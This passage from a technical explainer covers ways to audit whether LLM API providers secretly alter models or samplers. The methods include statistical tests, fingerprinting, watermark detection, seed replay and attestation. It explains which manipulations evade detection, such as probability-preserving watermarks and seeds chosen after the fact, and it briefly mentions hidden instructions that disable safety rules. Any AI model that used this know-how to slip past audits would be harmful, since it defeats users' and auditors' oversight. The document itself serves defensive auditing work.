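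The researchers mixed responses from an altered model into those from the declared one and averaged each test's power over all proportions from 0 to 100%. They allowed each method 100 requests to the service. The prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, the temperature was 0.5, and responses had at most 30 tokens. Against 4-bit compression, the rank test's average power was 39% for Gemma-2-9B, 64% for Llama-3.2-3B and 59% for Mistral-7B. The kernel test used 10 responses to each of 10 prompts, less than half the data that Gao and colleagues used, and its average power was 21%, 63% and 50% for the same models. Neither method reliably detected 8-bit compression.

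Hidden instructions meant to disable a model's safety rules were much easier to detect. The rank test detected them 86 to 90% of the time, and the kernel test 75 to 82%. A KS test on the same log-rank scores did almost as well on these instructions, but detected 4-bit Gemma only 2% of the time. It pooled the scores from all prompts, so variation between prompts probably hid the small change. When another experiment altered temperature and top-p, the rank test had more power than the other two.

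The two main methods mostly agreed about commercial services, with one exception. The kernel test always flagged Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, while the rank test did so only 19% of the time. The service left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the kernel test flagged the model 21% of the time.

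Zhu and colleagues note that their test requires a local copy of the declared model, which rules out most commercial models, whose weights are private, and that they did not try it against a provider who knows exactly how it works. The test also reduces each response to one number, its log-rank score, so it cannot detect a manipulation that leaves the distribution of these scores unchanged for every prompt, even with more prompts.

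### Separating a changed temperature from a changed model

Both tests flag any sufficiently large difference from the reference, but honest services also differ from it. Some use their own temperature or a repetition penalty when the caller doesn't set one, or add standard instructions to the prompt. In *API-TAIL*, a company preprint from October 2026, Mei, Tian and colleagues try to distinguish such choices from sending some requests to a cheaper model.

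For each response, their method divides the difference between surprisal and entropy, $D$, by its standard deviation to get a score $z$, which depends on the temperature $T$ that the checker assumes. They then try every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and choose the one at which the scores of all responses add up to nearly zero. In the four-candidate example, 200-token responses sampled at 0.7 have an average $z$ of about −3 if the checker assumes a temperature of 1, and zero if the checker assumes 0.7.

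A changed temperature shifts all responses in the same direction, so fitting the temperature removes its effect. But if one response in ten comes from another model, some of those responses contain tokens to which the declared model assigns very low probability at any reasonable temperature. The researchers count the responses whose $z$ is still above 3 after the fit. To set the threshold for this count, they simulate audits under 16 to 19 honest configurations, including various penalties, calculate the 95th percentile for each, and use the highest.

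When the test was run on 26 honest endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, with 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any endpoint. When another model supplied 10% of the responses, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. The previous version of Qwen was the hardest substitute to detect. In one setting with long responses, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when that version answered a quarter of 400 requests.

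With the same honest configurations and 200 requests, the rank and kernel tests detected none of the 10% substitutions that Mei and colleagues tried. Both tests may still be useful when the checker knows the settings. Here, their thresholds had to tolerate the temperature changes that they normally detect, and the competing method's developers had adapted both tests. *API-TAIL* without the fitted temperature also lost all its power in three of the four main settings.

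Although the method discards the effect that someone checking the sampler wants to find, its fitted temperature can still be useful. On honest responses with a requested temperature of 0.5, the fitted temperature averaged 0.498, so a value of 0.7 would be suspicious. But replacing 10% of the responses with another model's raised the average to 0.567, so a shift alone does not prove that someone changed the temperature.

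Mei and colleagues also checked directly whether services applied the requested temperature setting. They sent 20 prompts at temperatures 0 and 1 and compared the first 16 tokens of the answers. Six of the 36 endpoints they checked this way appeared not to apply the setting.

### Fingerprints from short answers

Even one-word answers can help identify a model. A study from July 2026 gave 165 models available through OpenRouter trivial requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. Models gave some answers more often than others, and the median entropy of the answers to a question was 1 bit (0.69 nats), the same as for a fair coin toss. When one model's answers were split in half, the two halves were about ten times closer to each other than answers from different models were.

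With 40 combinations of question and language, the error rate for verifying a model's identity was 7.3%, at a threshold where false alarms and misses were equally common. Eight combinations, or roughly a hundred requests with one output token each, kept the error rate below 11%. A test this small is too inaccurate to justify an accusation by itself. The study also found an endpoint sold as a proprietary flagship model whose answers were indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model.

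One-word answers also make it easier to estimate a KL divergence from counts, because there are few categories and every answer is drawn from the same distribution. A sampler that favoured a particular answer would change the counts directly. A lower temperature would also change them, by making common answers more common, so a changed fingerprint does not necessarily mean that the model has changed.

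*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts near the limit of what a model can recall, including questions to which it repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. The test detected all 155 substitutions and flagged none of the 16 honest controls, though with so few controls the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. In an audit of 28 endpoints on six platforms, seven were inconsistent with their references. Recall of this kind should depend less on the sampler than free text does. If a service passes such a test but fails a two-sample test, a change in its settings or sampler is therefore a more likely explanation than a completely different model.

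### Testing for a watermark without the key

The key that would reveal an undeclared watermark is normally secret. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for an outside auditor who lacks the key but can ask the provider for text with the watermark switched on or off.

The auditor uses the first 50 tokens of the suspect text as a prompt and collects 16 watermarked and 16 unwatermarked responses. A second language model, trained on pairs of such texts, turns each text into a list of numbers. Three scores then measure whether the suspect text is closer to the watermarked or the unwatermarked responses. A fourth score uses the average surprisal and how much surprisal varies from token to token.

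Some watermarking schemes raise surprisal and others lower it. In the four-candidate example, adding 1 to the logits of B and D raises the average surprisal from 1.142 to 1.261 nats, while adding 1 to A's logit lowers it to 0.935. For the fourth score, the auditor therefore finds the direction of the shift from the two reference sets and then ranks the suspect text within each. With 16 texts in a set, the smallest possible p-value is 1/17, or about 6%, which is too large for a test at the 5% level. The researchers combine the four scores and calibrate the result on a larger collection of unwatermarked texts.

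The experiments covered seven schemes, using two models and two collections of text. The AUC was at least 0.993 for Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green-list watermark. It was lower for the two schemes designed to preserve the model's probabilities, at 0.896 to 0.957 for SynthID and 0.826 to 0.920 for the other.

The test can detect even schemes that preserve the probabilities, probably because these schemes preserve them only on average over many keys. With one fixed key, the same preceding words can lead to the same choice again and again, and comparing many responses can reveal this repetition.

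The method tests something narrower than whether someone has manipulated the sampler. A manipulation that affects both reference sets will not help tell them apart.

### Identical answers

Replacing only the random numbers leaves every test statistic for a single text unchanged, provided the new numbers are also spread evenly. But if the sampler uses the same numbers for every request, it gives the same answer whenever a prompt is repeated.

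How suspicious duplicate responses are depends on how predictable the answer should be. If every step is like the open steps in the example, two honest ten-token responses are identical with probability 0.365¹⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. Twenty responses form 190 pairs, so the chance of any duplicate among them is less than 1%. If every step is like the near-certain ones, two honest ten-token responses match 36% of the time, so duplicates alone are not evidence of manipulation. The checker should therefore draw the same number of responses from the reference model and compare the number of duplicates in the two sets.

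Duplicates can also reveal a sampler that chooses from a small number of seeds. With 1,000 equally likely seeds, the chance that at least one has repeated reaches 50% after about 38 requests and is above 99% after 100. Small numerical differences can make two responses diverge even when they use the same random numbers, so the checker should look for long identical openings as well as complete copies.

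Counting duplicates is a poor general-purpose test. When Gao and colleagues used a kernel that counts only exact matches, it detected just 4 to 5% of watermarked and compressed versions on the Wikipedia prompts. Counting duplicates is suited to detecting reused random numbers because they produce far more matches than any ordinary change to the probabilities.

Several legitimate settings also produce identical answers:

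- At temperature zero, nearly all tokens have rank 1, whereas reused random numbers at temperature 1 give a normal mix of ranks.
- A caller who sets a fixed seed is asking for the same random numbers each time. The checker should leave the seed unset or change it with every request.
- A service may store answers and return them when it receives the same or a similar request. Fireworks AI disclosed such a cache at the time of Gao and colleagues' audit. Changing a word in the prompt avoids a cache that requires an exact match, but not one that also matches similar prompts.
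- A watermark that takes its random numbers from a key can repeat them by design.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the main methods by what the checker needs and what the researchers tested.

| Method | What the checker needs | Responses from the service | Tested on altered sampling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel test, Gao and colleagues | Responses from a trusted copy | 250 | Yes: a watermark and two other temperatures |
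| Rank test, Zhu and colleagues | The model's weights | 100 | Yes: temperature and top-p |
| *API-TAIL*, Mei and colleagues | The model's weights | 200 | No: substituted models only, with altered settings treated as honest |
| One-word answers | Earlier answers from the declared model | About 100, one token each | No: comparisons between models |
| Watermark test, Wang and colleagues | A switch for the watermark | 32 per text, plus about 12,000 for training | Yes: seven watermarks |

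A checker who has the weights and the seed often needs much less text. Karvonen and colleagues replayed the draws and distinguished a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while the kernel test used up to 12,500 tokens from the service.

None of the experiments with the kernel test, the rank test or *API-TAIL* used a sampler that favours a fixed list of words, so the tests' power against that manipulation is unknown. The responses they collect would still help detect it. Because the honest sampler and the tested one answer the same prompts, a checker who suspects a certain group of words can compare how often it occurs in each set of responses. If the group makes up 1% of 12,500 honest tokens, it occurs about 125 times. Doubling its odds raises this to about 248, a difference of 11 standard deviations if tokens are independent.

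## Which manipulations leave no trace in the text, and what evidence would reveal them?

Collecting more responses helps detect a manipulation only if the manipulation changes how often something occurs in them. Any test flags some possible texts and not others. If a manipulated sampler produces every text with the same probability as an unmanipulated one, it also produces flagged texts with the same probability. A test that flags 1% of the unmanipulated sampler's texts will then flag 1% of the manipulated sampler's, whatever statistic or threshold it uses.

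Even a manipulation that changes the probabilities can escape notice if it affects only one or two words, because ordinary variation hides the evidence in the text.

### A watermark that changes no probabilities

Cryptographers have studied samplers that don't change the model's probabilities, because such samplers would make ideal watermarks. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) begins with a simple scheme that works for a single response. It writes each token as a string of bits, about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, and uses the model's probabilities to calculate how likely the next bit is to be 1. The secret key is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one per bit. The sampler writes a 1 if the key's number is no larger than the probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise. To anyone without the key, each bit has exactly the probability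 the model gives it.

Someone with the key can check whether the bits depend on the key's numbers. If the number for a bit is 0.2, a 1 scores ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, and a 0 scores ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. The average score per bit is 1 in text unrelated to the key, and watermarking raises it by the average entropy of a bit in nats. Over 500 bits that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the watermark adds about 347 to the average total, more than 15 times the standard deviation of 22 in unrelated text. The calculation doesn't require the prompt or the model, but no test without the key can do better than chance.

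### Why one key cannot serve two responses

The scheme fails if the sampler reuses the same list of numbers. Suppose the probability of a 1 at some position is 0.5 in one response and 0.3 in another. Honest sampling would produce the same bit in both 50% of the time. If both responses use the same number, the bits agree whenever that number is below 0.3 or above 0.5, which happens 80% of the time. Each response still has the right probabilities when averaged over all possible keys, but the provider has only one key, so its responses are correlated.

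An ordinary configuration choice can have the same effect. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. For every token in the vocabulary, vLLM draws a random number and divides the token's probability by it, then picks the token with the largest result. This is another form of the Gumbel-max trick. If a user sends many prompts in one batch with the same seed, every prompt gets the same random numbers at the same step. A token with a probability of 5% and a random number of 0.01 then has about an 83% chance of being picked in every response that gives it that probability at that step.

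When requests share a random seed, each response is still an exact sample from the model, so no test of one response can reveal the fault. Comparing responses can reveal it, even when the prompts differ. Liu and Han had models continue the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. In five of the models, 6 to 9% of continuations under a shared seed began with the same three words as another continuation, compared with at most 0.3% when each request had its own seed. Looking for duplicate answers to one prompt would also reveal the fault, but comparing responses to different prompts lets the checker use ordinary traffic.

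Reusing a shared seed can make a model's output much more repetitive when that output becomes training data. Liu and Han trained a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on its own output for three rounds. The share of distinct 4-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 when every round used the same shared seed, but only to 0.95 when each round used a new one.

### What undetectability promises

Christ and colleagues solve the problem of reused keys by making the numbers depend on the response. The sampler first draws tokens with real randomness until their total surprisal reaches a set amount, say 128 bits. It then generates the numbers for the rest of the response from these opening tokens and the secret key. Two responses share numbers only if they have the same opening. Even after a billion responses, the chance that the next one repeats an earlier opening is less than 1 in 10²⁹.

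In their definition of undetectability, a tester is connected to either the watermarked model or the original and has to work out which. The tester may send any prompts, choose each one based on earlier answers, and query a copy of the original for comparison, but does not have the secret key. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient test gives a particular verdict noticeably more often for one model than for the other. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length.

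The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same unproven assumption.

This guarantee is slightly weaker than a guarantee of identical probabilities. Christ and colleagues prove that a tester with unlimited computing time could collect responses and try every possible key until one matched far more of them than expected by chance. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

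### The need for entropy

If a model always answers "Paris" to some question, any change to the answer is visible, so the answer can't carry a hidden watermark. More generally, at most $2^t$ answers can have a surprisal of $t$ bits or less, because each has a probability of at least $2^{-t}$. A checker can estimate how often each occurs by repeating the question. This is feasible for 10 bits, where there are at most 1,024 such answers, but for 100 bits there could be about 10³⁰. Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme marks answers with a surprisal of up to $t$ bits, a checker can detect it with a number of requests that grows exponentially with $t$.

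In the earlier example, 20 responses were enough to expose the sampler that always picks "yes" because it changes an answer with a surprisal of only one bit. An undetectable scheme must sample such answers normally. It must also sample the start of a longer answer normally until enough surprisal has accumulated. Accumulating 128 bits takes about 80 tokens if every step is like the open steps in the four-candidate example, and about 365 if every step is like the near-certain ones.

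Whether an undetectable scheme can mark a response depends on the surprisal of that response, not on the model's average entropy. Christ and colleagues give the example of a model that usually stops at once but writes a long random string 1% of the time. Its average entropy can be arbitrarily high, yet an undetectable scheme can mark only about 1% of its responses.

*Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) extends the theory to predictable text that someone edits afterwards. The 2023 scheme worked on such text only if a large block stayed unchanged. Later schemes survived more editing but needed many tokens whose surprisal was on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 17 bits for GPT-4. The new scheme needs only one bit of surprisal at a constant share of the tokens in a sufficiently long stretch. It can survive random replacement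 of almost half the tokens, assuming that learning parity with noise, which amounts to solving a system of equations with some wrong answers, is hard enough.

These proofs cover only changes to which of many equally legitimate texts the model outputs. Such changes can carry a watermark or other hidden data, so they matter for the compromised servers that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues studied. The proofs do not apply to a sampler that makes a model recommend one product noticeably more often, because counting the recommendations is an efficient test that would detect it.

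### One decisive word in 500 tokens

Suppose a model writes a 500-token credit assessment. At the recommendation, it gives "reject" a probability of 99.3% and "approve" 0.7%, but a manipulated sampler picks "approve". That word has a surprisal of about 5 nats at a step with an entropy of 0.04 nats, so the text's total surprisal is about 5 nats higher than expected.

If the surprisal of each token has a standard deviation of 1.5 nats and the tokens are independent, the total surprisal has a standard deviation of about 34 nats. The manipulation shifts the total by 0.15 standard deviations, so a test that flags 1% of honest texts would flag about 1.5% of texts with this manipulation.

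The standard deviation can be smaller in practice. In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs, which excluded improbable candidate tokens, it was 0.59 to 0.93 nats per token, depending on the model. The standard deviation for a 500-token text is then 13 to 21 nats, which makes the shift 0.24 to 0.38 standard deviations. The test would still catch fewer than 3% of the manipulated texts.

A checker who had chosen in advance to test the recommendation could do far better. An honest sampler writes "approve" there only 0.7% of the time, so a test that flags every "approve" has a false-alarm rate of 0.7% and catches every forced "approve". This agrees with the Chernoff–Stein calculation, in which a false-alarm rate of 1% requires 4.6 nats of divergence.

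A checker who doesn't know where to look has to allow for 500 possible places. Keeping the total false-alarm rate at 1% then requires a p-value of 0.00002 at a single token, or a surprisal of nearly 11 nats. A surprisal of 5 nats is unremarkable, since in Karvonen and colleagues' honest text from Llama-3.1-8B, 1% of tokens were above 4.2 nats and 0.1% were above 5.3.

If the model had given "approve" a probability of 40%, knowing where in the text to look would not help much, because an honest sampler would often choose the same word. Repeating the prompt would help, because in ten assessments of the same applicant, an honest sampler would choose "approve" every time in only about one of every 10,000 such sets.

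Repeating requests reveals a manipulation only if it also affects the repeated requests. If the manipulation forces "approve" in one request out of 1,000, a model that would otherwise recommend approval 0.7% of the time does so about 0.8% of the time, and the checker needs roughly 63,000 responses for that difference to reach three standard deviations. If the manipulation affects only one particular applicant, test prompts about other people will never reveal it.

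A human reviewer or another model can check the meaning of the text by comparing the recommendation with the income and payment history in the applicant's file. An approval that contradicts the file is a reason to investigate, even if every word is statistically ordinary. The reviewer should rely on the file rather than the model's explanation, because once "approve" is in the text, the model may write plausible reasons for it. Models also make mistakes without manipulation, so the reviewer needs to know how often unmanipulated assessments contradict the file. Even a clear contradiction does not show whether the sampler, the model or the prompt caused it.

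### Replaying the draws

A checker who has the seed can work out which token the sampler should have picked at each step, instead of judging how plausible its choice was. Karvonen and colleagues call their method for doing this Token-DiFR, for "token divergence from reference". The shared seed lets the provider and the checker generate the same random numbers. The checker runs the finished text through the reference model, recomputes the choice at each position, and compares it with the token in the text.

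Exact agreement is too strict a requirement, because rounding can reverse the order of two nearly tied candidates. The method therefore measures how far the token in the text was from winning. In an equivalent form of the Gumbel-max trick, each candidate's total is its logit $u_i$ plus the temperature $T$ times its random number $g_i$. If the text contains token $x$, its score is

$$\delta = \max_i\,(u_i + T g_i) - (u_x + T g_x)$$

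A token that wins the recomputed draw scores zero. In the four-candidate example, suppose the random numbers for A, B, C and D at temperature 1 are 0.2, 0.9, −0.3 and 1.1. Their totals are 2.503, 2.692, 0.799 and 1.100, so the sampler should pick B. If the text has A instead, the score is 0.189, and if it has C, the score is 1.893. A rounding error of 0.01 could not explain either. But if A's total had been 2.690, an error of that size could have put it ahead of B, so its score of 0.002 would hardly count as evidence.

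The checker averages the scores over many tokens. It caps each score so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average, and it gives the maximum score to any token that top-k or top-p should have removed.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. The declared settings were a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 50. The honest baseline included runs on two types of GPU, the A100 and the H200, because a method that mistook a hardware difference for manipulation would be useless in practice.

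The headline result is an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit compression within 300 tokens. An AUC averages over all false-alarm rates, including rates too high for any checker to accept, so the table gives the AUC only for false-alarm rates below 1%, scaled so that 0.5 is still chance. The results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
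|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model compressed to 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens compressed to 8 bits | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The failure in the last row occurs because a temperature of 1.1 usually produces the same token as the correct temperature, and when it produces a different one, the score is at most a tenth of the difference between two random numbers. Only 0.1% of the scored tokens in these texts had a score above 0.21. In honest text generated on an A100 and checked on an H200, 1% of tokens scored above 0.61, so the harmless difference in hardware affected the scores more than the wrong temperature did.

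Average surprisal, which does not use the seed, detected the higher temperature. Replay also detected it within a few thousand tokens when both sides used the same hardware and software. The two measures therefore complement each other, and the researchers recommend running several detectors in parallel.

Detection also depends on how the scores are averaged. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and a baseline that included both types of processor, the plain average failed to detect the faulty sampler that picks at random between the top two candidates in 1% of steps. Setting all but the largest 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging gave perfect detection at 10,000 tokens.

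Replay can detect a forced approval in the credit assessment from a single text, even if the checker does not know which word to look at. If the seed should have produced "reject" and the text has "approve", the score is typically about 5. In honest Llama-3.1-8B text, excluding tokens that the cut-offs should have removed, only about one token in 100,000 scored above 4.3. A 500-token text would contain a score that high by chance about 0.5% of the time, and about two-thirds of forced approvals would score above 4.3.

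Replay can also reveal a manipulation that changes only the random numbers, because it looks like a wrong seed to the checker. When Karvonen and colleagues used the wrong seed, 76 to 85% of tokens still matched, because a single next token often has nearly all the probability. In honest runs, more than 97% usually matched. An undeclared watermark of the kind that Christ and colleagues designed should fail the check in the same way. Their proof that the watermark is undetectable still holds, because it applies to a tester who has the model's responses but not the random numbers that an honest sampler would have used.

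Liu and Han's experiment supports this. They rebuilt the random numbers for text from two models and, with one correction for each response that diverged, predicted 98% of the tokens. They also predicted at least 97% of the tokens that were not the model's top candidate. With numbers from another seed, they predicted only 4% of those tokens.

### What replay takes on trust

The result depends first on the reference model. If the checker's copy of the weights came from a tampered source, the provider's text could match that copy perfectly and still come from a manipulated model.

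The checker also needs the complete sampling specification and the full prompt. Karvonen and colleagues saw the effect of a mismatch when they audited five public services for Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They used temperature zero, which requires no seed because the sampler should always pick the top candidate. Three services differed from the reference more than their advertised settings would suggest or more than an 8-bit version did. For two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, the researchers traced much of the difference to an older prompt format with an older hidden instruction, which is a different specification rather than evidence of a bad sampler. A clean result at temperature zero would also not show how the service behaves at other temperatures.

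If a smaller model drafts tokens in advance, the checker must also know how the software arrived at each token. Karvonen and colleagues propose a method for this but have not tested it.

If a provider can choose the seed after seeing what text it produces, every token may match when a checker replays the sampling, even though the text is no longer a random draw. Suppose a recommendation has a 10% chance of appearing under honest sampling. If the provider generates ten texts from different seeds, there is a 65% chance that at least one contains the recommendation, and each text will pass replay. To rule this out, the caller can supply the seed, or the provider can publish a binding record of it before receiving the prompt. If the provider publishes the seed only afterwards, the checker can confirm that the seed produces the text, but not that the seed was chosen at random.

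*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that records the seed and sampling rules in a receipt so that others can reproduce the text. Its developers report that 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 processors matched exactly, down to the logits. Between A100 and H100 processors, the logits differed by about 0.0000001, so the system assigns separate groups of checkers to each processor type. On identical hardware, a test of equality could replace the score for near-ties, but the receipt still cannot show why the provider used that seed.

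### Checking the software instead of the text

Code signing and hardware attestation instead address whether the provider ran the approved software. In code signing, the developer signs each program file with a private key. Changing a file invalidates its signature, and a properly configured server then refuses to run the file. In hardware attestation, a processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. Someone elsewhere can compare that fingerprint with the approved version's.

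Either method can expose a replaced sampler before it produces any text, even one whose output would pass every statistical test. But approved software can be faulty. The sampling errors Anthropic described in 2025 came from code and settings the company itself had deployed, so valid signatures would not have prevented them. Replay against a correct reference could have revealed them.

Attestation also covers only what the processor measures. If the fingerprint includes the program but not its settings, an undeclared logit bias will leave the fingerprint unchanged. A component outside the measured system could also alter the text before it reaches the user. The attested software would have to sign each response, together with its prompt, settings and seed, so the user can verify that the text came from that software. Even then, the user must trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever approved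 the code.

In one method that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the provider sends compressed records of the model's internal calculations along with the text. The method detected 4-bit compression of the model with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. But it cannot verify the sampler, because a provider could write any text, run it through the correct model afterwards, and produce valid records.

A zero-knowledge proof would be stronger evidence. It lets a provider prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the model's weights, and the calculation could in principle include the sampling step. These proofs still take too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, and another that would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token response from a 13-billion-parameter model.
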